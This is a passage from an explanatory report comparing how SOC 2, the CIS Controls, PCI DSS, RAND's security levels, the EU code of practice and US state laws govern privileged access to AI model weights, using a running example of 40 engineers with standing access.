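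The result would change if the first company had promised customers that no employee has permanent access to sensitive systems. Even if its quarterly reviews ran perfectly, the accountant would have to conclude that they were the wrong control for keeping that promise. Commitments can appear in contracts, service agreements or public statements, so a sentence on a company's website may affect what the accountant expects. But like the contracts that matter under ISO 27001, these commitments may cover customers' data and not the weights.

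As under ISO 27001, the stricter company also has more chances to fail. Over six months its engineers make about 2,080 requests, while the first company carries out only two reviews. Any request in the accountant's sample that lacked an approval would be an exception. The difference between the companies' controls is visible in the full reports, which describe them, but not to somebody who knows only that both companies have clean Type 2 reports.

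### Controls that other organisations operate

Few AI companies own all the computers that store their weights. If a cloud host stores the weights, its staff maintain the disks and control who enters the building. The AICPA calls the host a subservice organisation if its controls are necessary, together with the company's own, to give reasonable assurance that the company meets its commitments.

The company can deal with the host in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the description includes the host's relevant controls and the accountant examines them too, which requires the host's cooperation. Under the carve-out method, the description identifies the host's service and the kinds of controls the company assumes the host has, but the accountant does not test them. METR's report uses the carve-out method for Amazon Web Services.

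If the two-hour company carves out its host, the report contains no tests of how many of the host's administrators can reach the storage, even if the accountant thoroughly tested the approvals for the 40 engineers. A customer can ask for the host's SOC 2 report, but that report may in turn carve out a data centre operator. Encryption may limit what the host's staff can read, depending on who holds the keys. The AI company is still responsible for managing the risk, because CC9.2, another common criterion, covers risks from vendors and business partners.

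The software that handles the access requests raises a similar problem. If the two-hour company buys it from an outside provider, anyone who controls the software might be able to grant themselves access. BDO advises companies to list every tool that supports their controls, decide whether each provider is an ordinary vendor or a subservice organisation, and have controls over those tools.

The AICPA has a different examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, in which companies cannot carve anything out in this way. The AICPA explains that management is responsible for all the controls in its security programme, including those a third party performs, and that the description has to address them all. A SOC for Cybersecurity examination usually covers a whole organisation, whereas a SOC 2 examination generally covers the systems behind a particular service.

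Some controls are the customer's job. The AICPA calls them complementary user entity controls, and the company has to describe those it relies on. If the law firm manages its own lawyers' accounts on the AI service, it has to close the account of a lawyer who leaves. CC6.2 reflects this division by applying only to users whose access the company administers. The AI company could have a clean opinion while a former lawyer still reads client files through an account the law firm forgot to close. This makes little difference for the weights, since customers normally have no access to them.

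### Whether the company writes its own test

The objection that an ISO 27001 auditor relies on rules the company wrote also applies to SOC 2. The company chooses and describes the controls, and the accountant judges them against promises the company made.

The AICPA replies that the accountant must also judge whether the controls are suitably designed, using criteria the company did not write. Suppose the description said that any of the 40 engineers may add a friend to the list, that nobody else approves it, and that people stay on the list after they leave the company. Even if the control operated exactly as described all year, it would conflict with CC6.2, which requires authorisation before access is granted and removal once access is no longer authorised. The company could also hardly claim to have considered segregation of duties under CC6.3. An accountant who gave a clean opinion on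 that design would have misapplied the criteria.

Accountants must also examine how a review works, not just whether it took place. Schellman tells companies to expect questions about who performs a review, what that person considers, what would prompt further investigation, and how the company resolves any problems found. A director who approves all 40 names in two minutes without knowing what the engineers do would struggle to answer these questions.

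EY reports that, under the AICPA's 2022 guidance, companies should disclose their main commitments in enough detail for readers to understand them, and that referring to a description published elsewhere is often insufficient. Under auditor independence rules, an accountant who designs or installs a client's information systems may lack the independence needed to examine them.

This reply holds for a company with plainly bad controls, but it is much weaker for one with lenient controls that a reasonable accountant could accept, such as permanent access for 40 engineers and a yearly review. A yearly review can count as "periodic", the criteria only require the company to consider least privilege, and two competent accountants could disagree about whether 40 people is too many. The criteria prevent the company from writing the whole test, but it still has a lot of influence over how difficult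 the test is.

Customers can make the test harder by asking for stricter promises. A large customer could insist on a contract under which nobody at the AI company has standing access to the systems that hold the customer's data, and the accountant would then have to consider that commitment if it fell within the examination. A company can also commit to following another framework. EY advises companies to consider whether the frameworks they have adopted amount to service commitments. The AICPA's guide also provides for a combined examination, known as SOC 2+, in which the accountant applies another framework's requirements alongside the trust services criteria. A SOC 2 report can therefore include a fixed rule about administrators even though the AICPA did not write one.

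## CIS Controls and PCI DSS: fixed minimum rules

PCI DSS and the CIS Controls set time limits that don't depend on how a company scores its own risks. PCI DSS requires companies to review everyone's access to their payment card systems at least every six months. The CIS Controls call for disabling accounts that nobody has used for 45 days.

In the ISO 27001 example, two companies with the same storage treated their 40 engineers differently because they disagreed about how likely a theft was. If the storage had held card numbers instead of model weights, PCI DSS would have required both companies to review access every six months. An assessor can check that by comparing two dates, which takes much less judgment than deciding whether a likelihood of 2 out of 5 is realistic.

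A company that scores its own risks has a reason to score them low, since a high score leads to controls that cost money and slow its engineers down. When thieves take card numbers from a shop, much of the harm falls on cardholders and banks, so the shop is badly placed to decide how much risk is acceptable. PCI DSS doesn't let the shop set its own minimum controls. The same argument would apply to model weights if thieves could use them to harm people outside the AI company.

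Fixed rules also help companies that have nobody able to do a good risk assessment, such as an AI start-up with 15 staff and one part-time administrator. According to CIS, a consortium of companies, government agencies and individuals introduced the Controls in 2008. The introduction reproduced in CSF Tools' *Critical Security Controls v8.1* (2025) says the consortium had the modest goals of identifying the most common and important attacks and helping people start on the defences that mattered most. If attackers use the same few techniques against most companies, a defence that works at one will probably work at another, so the start-up can copy it. This reasoning is weaker for model weights, because few companies hold anything similar and a list based on everyday attacks may do little against a bribed engineer.

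### The CIS safeguards on accounts and access

CIS (2024) published version 8.1 of the Controls in June 2024 and calls its contents "prescriptive, prioritized, and simplified". It still seems to be current, since CIS (2026) released a Spanish translation in March 2026. Each control consists of several safeguards, or specific actions for the company to take.

CIS sorts the safeguards into three implementation groups. The first, IG1, is the starting point, and MOREnet's *CIS Critical Controls Version 8.1* describes it as essential and basic. IG2 adds safeguards to those in IG1, and IG3 contains all the safeguards. A company chooses its own group according to its resources and risks, so some self-assessment remains even under CIS. Of the 14 safeguards in Controls 5 and 6, which cover accounts and access, nine are in IG1, IG2 adds four, and IG3 adds one.

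The table paraphrases the safeguards from CIS that matter most for administrators. The last column gives the lowest group that includes each one.

| Safeguard | What the company does | Interval or deadline | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Keeps an inventory of all accounts and checks that every active account is authorised | At least quarterly | IG1 |
| 5.3 | Deletes or disables dormant accounts, where the system allows it | After 45 days of inactivity | IG1 |
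| 5.4 | Gives administrators a separate account for privileged work | None | IG1 |
| 5.5 | Keeps an inventory of service accounts, with owner and purpose, and checks that every active one is authorised | At least quarterly | IG2 |
| 6.1 | Follows a documented process for granting access to new staff and people who change roles | None | IG1 |
| 6.2 | Follows a process for revoking access when people leave, lose a right or change roles | Immediately | IG1 |
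| 6.5 | Requires multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts, where the system allows it | None | IG1 |
| 6.8 | Defines the rights each role needs and checks that all privileges are authorised | At least annually | IG3 |
| 12.8 | Keeps separate computing resources for administrative work, without internet access | None | IG3 |

Multi-factor authentication means logging in with at least two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical security key, so a thief who has only an administrator's password can't get in.

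The quarterly check in 5.1 covers whether each account should exist, not which rights it should have. For example, an engineer who left the weights team two years ago but still works for the company has a legitimate account, so it passes the check every quarter. The account never becomes dormant because the engineer uses it every day for other work. Only 6.8 requires a recurring check of the rights themselves, and that check is annual and applies only in IG3. A company in IG1 or IG2 depends on 6.2, under which it should have removed the engineer's access on the day of the move. If the manager forgot, the recurring checks in those groups would probably not reveal the mistake.

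Safeguards 5.4 and 12.8 limit the damage when somebody deceives an administrator. Under 5.4, administrators read email from an ordinary account, so a malicious attachment doesn't immediately run with administrator rights. Under 12.8, a company in IG3 also moves privileged work to systems with no internet access. The start-up in IG1 needs only the separate account.

None of these safeguards limits how long an administrator may hold a right. CIS stresses the importance of privileged access management tools in its introduction to Control 6, and companies can use them to grant elevated rights temporarily, but none of the control's eight safeguards requires such a tool. A company could follow every safeguard in the table while its 40 engineers kept standing access to the weights.

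### How CIS scores safeguard 6.8

CIS also publishes an assessment specification, which gives a calculation for each safeguard. To score 6.8, an assessor needs the company's documented process for assigning roles, its inventory of accounts and the date of the last validation. A company with no process fails, and one whose last validation was more than twelve months ago scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the number of accounts with an assigned role or group, divided by the total number in the inventory.

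A company where 480 of 500 accounts have a role would therefore score 96%. Suppose all 40 engineers have a role called "model research", which carries permanent read access to the weights. All of them count as correctly assigned. The score would still be 96% if the company moved 30 of them to a role without that access and made the other ten request access for four hours at a time. The company could reach 100% by giving the 20 accounts without a role any role, regardless of its access rights.

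The specification also differs slightly from Safeguard 6.8, which requires a check that all privileges are authorised. The specification instead counts the months since the last review of the "role-based access control process". On a literal reading, a company that reread its process document without checking anyone's actual rights might pass, although a careful assessor would probably object.

The scores for 6.1 and 6.2 are also based on documents. For 6.2, the assessor checks whether the written process covers departures, withdrawn rights and changes of role. A process that covers two of these earns 67%, and the calculation doesn't include whether managers removed anyone's access. The score for 6.5 is based on actual settings. It is the percentage of administrator accounts that require multi-factor authentication, so a company that requires it on 19 of 20 accounts scores 95%, even though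 an attacker may need only the one account without it.

Two assessors who follow these instructions should arrive at nearly the same number, which is what supporters of fixed rules want. But the easiest thing to count under 6.8 is the share of accounts with a role, and that share has little to do with how many people can copy the weights.

### Administrative privileges in version 7.1

Version 7.1 of the CIS Controls had a separate control for administrators. In it, CIS explained that misuse of administrative privileges was a primary way for attackers to spread inside a company, and described two common techniques. In one, the attacker tricks a user with administrator rights into opening a malicious file or website. In the other, the attacker guesses or cracks an administrator's password, which is easier when many people have administrator accounts.

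CIS (2021) reorganised the Controls by activity in version 8, which reduced the number of both controls and safeguards and spread the rules on administrators across several places. The table lists the nine parts of the old control with their nearest equivalents in version 8.1.

| Version 7.1 | Nearest equivalent in version 8.1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Inventory of administrative accounts | 5.1 | Moved, and now covers all accounts |
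| 4.2 Change default passwords | 4.7, on managing default accounts | Kept in a broader form |
| 4.3 Dedicated administrative accounts | 5.4 | Moved |
| 4.4 Unique passwords | 5.2 | Moved |
| 4.5 Multi-factor authentication for administrators | 6.5 | Moved |
| 4.6 Dedicated workstations for administrative tasks | 12.8 | Moved; logical separation is enough |
| 4.7 Limit access to scripting tools | No direct equivalent | Dropped as a separate rule |
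| 4.8 Log and alert on changes to administrative groups | General logging and alerting | Dropped as a separate rule |
| 4.9 Log and alert on failed administrator logins | General logging and alerting | Dropped as a separate rule |

Most of the old control remains, and the inventory in 5.1 now explicitly includes service accounts, such as the one a server uses to load model weights. The most serious loss is probably 4.8, under which a company would have received an alert if an administrator joined an administrative group to gain access to the weights. Under version 8.1, a company in IG2 collects logs centrally, sets up alerts for security events and reviews its logs at least weekly. It may well notice the change, but no safeguard specifically covers it.

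The changes from version 8 to 8.1 were small. CIS added and expanded definitions, clarified some safeguards and corrected typing errors. It aimed to create little or no extra work for existing users.

### What PCI DSS requires

The PCI Security Standards Council published version 4.0.1 of the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) in June 2024. The Council says this version corrected and clarified version 4.0 without adding or deleting any requirements. Malone (2026) reports in *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* that the Council asked for comments on 4.0.1 between 3 June and 20 July 2026. A revision may therefore follow, but the Council seems to have published no newer version by November.

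The PCI DSS requirements cover the systems that store, process or transmit card data (the cardholder data environment), along with systems that connect to it or could affect its security. OpenAI's compliance with PCI DSS therefore doesn't by itself mean that these rules apply to its model weights. The table paraphrases the requirements most relevant to privileged access, and its last column shows which were only recommendations until 31 March 2025.

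| Requirement | What the company must do | Interval or time limit | Mandatory only since 31 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2.1 | Define who gets access, based on business needs, job functions and least privilege | None | No |
| 7.2.2 | Assign access, including privileged access, on that basis | None | No |
| 7.2.3 | Have authorised staff approve privileges | None | No |
| 7.2.4 | Review all user accounts and their privileges, including vendors' accounts | At least every six months | Yes |
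| 7.2.5 | Give system and application accounts only the rights they need to operate | None | Yes |
| 7.2.5.1 | Review the access of those accounts | The company sets the interval in a risk analysis | Yes |
| 7.2.6 | Let only the responsible administrators query stored card data directly | None | No |
| 8.2.2 | Prevent the use of shared accounts except in exceptional circumstances | The time the circumstance requires | No |
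| 8.2.6 | Remove or disable inactive user accounts | Within 90 days of inactivity | No |
| 8.2.7 | Enable outside parties' remote-access accounts only when needed, and monitor their use | The period needed | No |
| 8.4.1 | Require multi-factor authentication when administrators enter the environment over a network | None | No |
| 8.6.1 | Prevent people from logging in with system accounts except in exceptional circumstances | The time the circumstance requires | Yes |
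| 10.2.1.2 | Log everything that people with administrative access do | None | No |

If the storage that the 40 engineers can read held card numbers, the company would first work out which jobs need access. Under SOC 2's criterion CC6.3, a company only has to consider least privilege, but PCI DSS requirement 7.2.2 makes it mandatory. If ten of the engineers never worked with the data, the company would have to remove their access. For the other 30, the assessor would check that each person's rights matched a documented approval from an authorised person.

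Every six months, the company must check that each person's access still fits their job, correct any access that doesn't, and then have management acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. An engineer who changes teams between reviews could keep the old access for about six months. An assessor could argue that this breaks PCI DSS requirement 7.2.2, because the access no longer matches the engineer's job. But the PCI Security Standards Council mentions checking access after a change of role only as good practice, while CIS safeguard 6.2 calls for removing the old access immediately. PCI DSS does require immediate removal when someone leaves the company.

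Requirement 7.2.6 would change the engineers' work the most. Apart from the administrators responsible for the database, staff may access stored card data only through an application or another method that limits what they can do. In the weights example, a comparable rule would let an engineer start a training run that loads the weights, but not open the storage and copy the files. PCI DSS doesn't limit the number of responsible administrators, so a company might try to name all 40 engineers as administrators, but it would then have to explain to the assessor why they all need that role.

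PCI DSS, like ISO 27001, raises the question of who counts as an administrator. The Council defines administrative access as increased privileges that allow an account to manage systems, networks or applications. An engineer who can only read files doesn't fit that definition, so 8.4.1 and 10.2.1.2 wouldn't apply. This matters little for card data, because neighbouring requirements cover most of what those two miss. Since 31 March 2025, nearly everyone who enters the environment over a network has needed multi-factor authentication or a login method that resists phishing. Companies must also log all individual users' access to card data and protect the logs from modification. They must review the logs of systems that hold card data at least daily, whereas the CIS Controls require weekly reviews.

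PCI DSS also has a rule for encryption keys that is close to multi-party approval. Under 3.7.6, when staff handle unencrypted keys by hand, no single person may know a whole key or carry out an operation with it alone. Each person knows only one component, which reveals nothing about the rest of the key. A company that encrypted its weights and handled the keys this way would make theft harder for one bribed engineer. But the rule covers only manual work with keys. If a storage system automatically decrypts files for anyone with read access, an engineer with that access can still copy them alone.

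### Which access has to end

Three requirements in the table limit access to when somebody needs it. Requirement 8.2.2 applies to shared accounts, such as a built-in administrator account whose password several people know. Staff may use one in an emergency when other ways of logging in have failed, but management must approve the use, and the company must be able to trace every action to one person. Requirement 8.6.1 sets almost the same conditions for a person who logs in with an account meant for software, such as a backup program. Under 8.2.7, a company that lets an outside firm maintain its database remotely must switch the firm's account on for the work and off afterwards.

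An employed administrator with a personal account, by contrast, may keep standing rights for years, as long as the job requires them, an authorised person has approved them and each six-monthly review confirms them. The 90-day rule in 8.2.6 removes access only from inactive accounts, and one login every three months keeps an account active. Another rule makes users log in again after 15 idle minutes, but it does not remove their access rights.

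PCI DSS mentions temporary elevation for employees only in the guidance on requirement 7.2.2, where it says companies "may wish to consider" it, under the name of privileged access management. An assessor couldn't fail a company for deciding against it.

The Council limits outside firms' access because access around the clock gives an attacker an entry point that is always open. An employee's account with permanent rights creates the same risk, but there are reasons to treat outsiders more strictly. A company can't inspect the computers of every firm that supports it and may not know who works there, while its own administrators may have to repair a system at night. The guidance still allows an outside firm to have access around the clock if the firm needs it and the company documents, justifies and monitors that access.

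### The 2025 deadline and late reviews

PCI DSS 4.0 introduced 64 new requirements in March 2022 (PCI Security Standards Council, 2025). Thirteen applied immediately to companies that used the new version. The other 51 were best practices until 31 March 2025, including the six-monthly review, the rules on system accounts and the wider rule on multi-factor authentication. An Attestation of Compliance from 2024 therefore doesn't show that the company reviewed its users' access every six months.

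The six-month interval is also slightly flexible. The PCI Security Standards Council defines it as 180 to 184 days, or the same day of each sixth month. A company that does a review three weeks late still passes if it already had a process for late reviews and followed it by noticing the delay promptly, finding the cause, doing the review as soon as possible and keeping records. If it simply forgot the review, it doesn't meet the requirement until it sets up that process, restores the schedule and completes at least one review on time.

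When a company is first assessed on six-monthly reviews, it needs to show only one review from the most recent six months, plus documented procedures for continuing them. In later years, it needs to show a review for every six-month period.

### The defined and customised approaches

Most companies will read these requirements as instructions to follow as written, which the Council calls the defined approach. The company implements the stated control, and the assessor follows the test procedures printed next to it. For Requirement 7.2.4, the assessor reads the policy, interviews the people responsible and examines the results of the reviews.

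If a legitimate technical or business constraint prevents a company from meeting a PCI DSS requirement, the company may use a compensating control. The control must provide a similar level of defence and go beyond what PCI DSS already requires. For example, if an old payment system can't disable inactive accounts, the company might block all network access to the system except from two supervised computers. The assessor must review the control every year. A compensating control can't make up for a task the company missed in the past, so extra monitoring now wouldn't excuse a missed review.

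Under the customised approach, added in version 4.0, the company doesn't need such a reason. Most requirements have an objective, and the company may design its own controls to meet it. For 7.2.4, the objective is that management periodically verifies that privileges are correct and that the company fixes any errors. The six-month interval isn't part of the objective, but the Council expects a customised control to provide at least as much security as the original requirement.

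The company from the SOC 2 example that grants access for two hours at a time might use this approach. It could argue that a second engineer checks every request, so access granted by mistake lasts two hours instead of six months. An assessor might accept that as better than the fixed rule, or might respond that managers must still check who is allowed to make and approve requests. Either way, they would focus more on how well the control works than on the review schedule.

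The customised approach takes a lot of work. The company has to describe the control in detail, analyse the risk at least once a year, get senior management's approval, test the control itself and keep evidence that it works. An assessor who did not help design the control then has to design new tests for it. Companies that use a self-assessment questionnaire can't choose this approach, and card brands and banks may restrict it further. The Council intends it for companies with mature risk management, so the 15-person start-up would probably stay with the fixed rules. The Council published additional guidance on compensating controls and the customised approach in June 2026, according to Malone.

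### Whether fixed rules keep up

Critics object that fixed rules become outdated and that companies do no more than the rules require. PCI DSS offers evidence of the first problem. Until 31 March 2025, a company could comply with seven-character passwords because the previous version's minimum still applied during the transition. The minimum is now 12 characters, or eight if a system can't handle 12. The six-monthly review became mandatory three years after the Council published it.

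The numbers are also partly arbitrary. CIS requires companies to disable dormant accounts after 45 days, and PCI DSS after 90. CIS requires them to review accounts quarterly but the rights of those accounts only once a year, while PCI DSS requires a review of both every six months. Two groups of experts chose different figures for similar problems, so it is hard to argue that either figure is exactly right. A supporter of fixed rules can answer that a roughly sensible number is still better than "regularly", even if nobody can prove it is the best number.

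The customised approach is a good answer to the worry that fixed rules become outdated, at least for large companies. If temporary elevation makes a six-monthly review seem outdated, a company doesn't have to wait for the next version of the standard. The Council can also update its advice between versions. In November 2026, for example, it released guidance on relationships with outside service providers, as Malone (2026) describes in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers*. But such supplements don't extend or replace any requirement, so a company may ignore them until the Council turns the advice into a rule.

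PCI DSS also lets companies set some intervals themselves, including how often they review system accounts under 7.2.5.1. The company sets the interval through a targeted risk analysis, a short study of a single question. It must name what it is protecting and from which threats, list what makes an attack more likely or more harmful, and justify the interval it chooses. It must revisit the analysis at least once a year. A company whose system accounts rarely change might review them annually, while one that creates new accounts every week might review them monthly.

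This flexibility brings back part of the problem that fixed rules were meant to solve, because the company again judges its own risk. It has less freedom than under ISO 27001, since it must be able to show that the interval is appropriate and effective, but two companies with the same accounts could still defend different intervals. CIS instead sets a quarterly minimum for service account reviews in all three groups, but those reviews cover whether each account is authorised, not which rights it has. For an AI company, reviewing service accounts could matter more than the rules for people, because the accounts that load weights onto servers run continuously and their excess rights go unnoticed.

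Neither the customised approach nor the targeted risk analysis does much to stop companies from doing only the minimum. A customised control only has to be as good as the fixed rule. Some companies have lost card data after passing an assessment. The PCI Security Standards Council describes its requirements as a minimum and lets companies decide whether to add to them.

In the SOC 2 example, the company with permanent access for 40 engineers reviewed its list every quarter. If its storage held card data and all 40 engineers were administrators who needed direct access, it could review the list half as often and still meet 7.2.4. The engineers' accounts would still have a total of 6,720 hours of access a week. PCI DSS sets no fixed limit on the number of administrators, so an assessor who thought 40 was too many would have to rely on least privilege, which requires the kind of judgment that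 fixed rules are supposed to avoid.

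## The case for access rules written for model weights

An AI company cannot cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card number. Whoever copies them can run the model without the company's restrictions for as long as they have suitable computers, and can pass it on to others. Access reviews every three or six months help much less against a thief who needs to copy the weights only once than against one who has to keep coming back for new customer records.

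*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, argues for stronger protection. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would pay only to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent for about 750 words. A foreign state might therefore find theft much cheaper than training its own model, and it could spend far more on the attempt than a criminal stealing payment card data would. The most capable attackers in the report are state operations with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

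The general frameworks were not designed for such attackers. SOC 2 starts from a company's promises to its customers, and PCI DSS applies to card data, so an auditor has little reason under either to ask whether a foreign intelligence agency could take the weights. An ISO 27001 risk assessment can include that threat, but the company judges how likely it is. RAND accepts that this flexibility suits companies that mainly risk their own money, but sees a problem when a theft could harm the wider public.

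Weights also allow defences that would make little sense for most other information. The weights of a leading model can fill a terabyte or more, so a company can slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves its systems, which wouldn't protect a card number short enough to memorise. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read the weights, so a company can have engineers query the model, or even train it further, through software that doesn't expose the files. A framework that also covers payroll records can hardly require either measure of everyone.

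### Five levels of security

RAND reports interviewing 32 experts, although its conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight in information security. Six others worked on information security for governments, six worked in the security industry, and the rest were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. The researchers also collected examples of real attacks and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins.

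They then sorted attackers into five categories by resources and existing access, and asked the experts to score how likely each category was to succeed with each method, from 1 to 5 in steps of 20 percentage points. Bribing or persuading an employee scored 1 for the two weakest categories but 4 for the third, which includes organised criminals and insiders. A 4 means one operation has a 60–80% chance of success against an average technology company with basic security. The researchers generally placed a defence at the lowest level where the attack it addresses scored above 1, so defences against bribery start at level 3.

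These scores are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and they agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers. Evidence from known attacks can't settle the matter, because many state operations never become public.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. These are the main ones on access:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who may reach the weights | Through what interface | With what approval or check |
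|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with up to $1,000 | Relevant groups of employees | No special interface, but encrypted storage | Multi-factor login and a log of each access |
| 2 | Professionals with up to $10,000 | Relevant employees, including the full development team | Servers only, from the internal network or a secure connection to it | A hardware security key, used for each action or again after a short period |
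| 3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and insiders | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the right | Software that makes copying difficult, or an isolated network | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy |
| 4 | State-backed groups with up to $10 million | The same limits, with stricter vetting | Special hardware, with a physical limit on output | No one or two people can physically reach the machines without further approval |
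| 5 | Top-priority state operations with up to $1 billion | The same limits, with physical protection for those who have access | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights | Nobody works with the system alone |

RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Some of the necessary equipment didn't exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies to build it.

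### What level 3 would change for the 40 engineers

At level 2, all 40 engineers in the running example could keep their access if they belonged to the team that develops the model. The company would have to keep the weights off laptops and frequently remove permissions that people no longer need, so the engineers whose project ended two years ago would lose theirs. The threat model for level 2 excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

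At level 3, a single engineer should no longer be able to take the model. Nobody may read the weight files directly from an ordinary networked computer. Engineers could instead use software that the security team has checked, which might accept text and return only the model's answers. For more flexible work, they could run their own programs on a server that limits how much data comes out. They could also work freely with the weights on a network without outside connections, in a room where security staff keep storage devices from entering or leaving.

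Under the level 3 benchmark, up to 100 people may use the server with limited output, up to 50 may work directly with the weights on the isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy, so a bribed engineer would have to deceive or recruit some of them. Neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 requires this kind of approval.

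At the example company, the restrictions on how engineers work would matter much more than the limits on their number. Its 40 engineers fit under the limits of 100 and 50, so the company would only have to reduce how many people can make copies.

One of RAND's examples of an output limit is a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a thief would need about 285 years to extract a one-terabyte model. Another example gives each researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte and allows perhaps 50 accounts. A thief who controlled all 50 could extract the same model in 20 months. A compressed copy or part of a model may be useful too, so the report advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which would cut the 20 months to two.

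These quotas also conflict with the report's suggestion to keep total output below about 1% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that limit is 10 gigabytes, which a single researcher could use up in ten months while staying within the quota. A company that adopted the quotas without doing this calculation would have a much weaker defence than the 1% figure implies.

The time limit on access is less precise. Level 3 bans persistent access and requires people to renew their permissions periodically, but RAND doesn't set an interval. A company could let its engineers renew every six months and argue that it complies. That would be closer to the six-monthly review in PCI DSS than to temporary elevation for a few hours.

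The benchmarks refer mainly to US government standards. Level 3 requires the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which covers contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. It also requires the top level of the Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors, once it is final. Level 4 requires controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, part of the government's security programme for cloud services. Level 5 requires the protection given to highly classified intelligence. None of the five benchmarks mentions ISO 27001 or SOC 2, so a company with both an ISO 27001 certificate and a clean SOC 2 report could still be at any of the lower levels.

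### The dispute over the number of people

The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless companies cut that number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

An attacker can approach anyone with access, and loyalty to the company may not be enough protection. RAND points out that a spy can hide who they work for and adapt their story to the target. An engineer who thinks AI companies are too secretive might help someone who claims to be campaigning for openness. Giving fewer people access also reduces the risk. With the invented 1% yearly risk per login used earlier, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 63% with 100 people and 18% with 20.

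Opponents can point out that 18% is still high, and that cutting the number of people with access from 40 to 20 would roughly halve the risk but have considerable drawbacks. If 40 people need a task done and only 20 can do it, work piles up. Engineers under pressure may then work around the rule, for example by keeping an extra copy of the weights on a less secure server, which would be easier to steal from than the original storage.

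RAND argues that restricted interfaces can ease much of this conflict, because a stolen login is less useful if it can't extract the model. This is convincing for most of the 40 engineers, who need to use the model more often than they need its files. But the administrators who run the restricted interface might be able to raise the output limit or give themselves new rights, so the argument is weaker for them. Level 3 helps by requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code, but a small group would still have unusual power. The case for limiting access to the low tens of people is strongest for these administrators, and reducing their number would disrupt research much less than reducing the number of engineers.

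The figures of 100, 50 and 20 look like a compromise between the two sides. The report does not derive them from a calculation, so they are open to the same objection as the 45-day and 90-day rules for dormant accounts in the CIS Controls and PCI DSS.

### RAND's guidance in 2026

The general guide that followed, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), is much less strict and covers AI systems of every kind. Users answer questions about their system, and the tool suggests controls that suit that system's risks. The advice is meant to align with established security standards, not to replace compliance frameworks.

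RAND's controls for model weights include encryption, storage on secure servers and access only for authorised staff, according to their roles and privileges. They don't limit the number of people with access, set an expiry date for that access or require a second approver. The company with 40 permanent holders could follow the access controls as long as it had authorised all 40. These controls may be reasonable for a small firm whose model nobody would spend $1 million to steal, but they give little guidance to a company whose model a foreign state might want.

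Another 2026 report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), is stricter but covers a different asset, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Companies can keep weights on a few servers, but these insights are also in code, documents and researchers' heads, and a spy may need only a short conversation to learn one. The report adds measures for insights on top of the 2024 levels for weights.

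At level 3 for insights, administrators get temporary elevation. Their short-lived credentials require a specific reason, such as a repair ticket, and the system automatically removes the rights after a defined period. At level 4, no individual can reach the most sensitive insights alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are clearer about temporary elevation than the 2024 report, but the company still chooses how long access lasts. Their rule covers administrators of systems that hold insights, such as code repositories, and wouldn't necessarily apply to weight storage.

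Both the 2024 report and the insights report carry a warning that their benchmarks are not a standard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that nobody should use theirs as a compliance checklist. The outside documents they cite most often all come from NIST.

### The EU code and American state laws

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means, and the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the code calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout a model's life to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft.

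Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025), a company should give access to unreleased weights only to the people and software that need it, and should check these authorisations at least every six months. It should also limit how many people can use interfaces that lack special protection against theft. The code sets no maximum number of people and no time limit on their access, and it has no general requirement for a second person to approve access.

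The 40 engineers could therefore keep standing access under the code if the company could show that each of them needed it. The code sets the same interval between checks as PCI DSS but applies it to the weights themselves. Signatories also accept that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk. If temporary elevation became normal at leading AI companies, a regulator could use this principle to argue that standing access was no longer enough.

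State laws in the US are less specific. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The framework must also explain how the developer takes account of national and international standards and accepted good practice. A developer could cite ISO 27001 there, but the law doesn't make a certificate sufficient. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

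The Illinois law takes effect on the same day. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that it requires developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access to weights. From 2028, large developers in Illinois will also need an annual independent audit. None of the three laws appears to limit how many people have access, set an expiry date for that access or require multi-party approval. An Illinois auditor may therefore have to rely largely on the company's own framework, as an ISO 27001 auditor relies on the company's policy.

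### Company safety frameworks

Several AI companies have policies that call for stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. In 2024, RAND observed that such policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, did not yet contain concrete security plans. RAND offered its own security levels partly to fill that gap.

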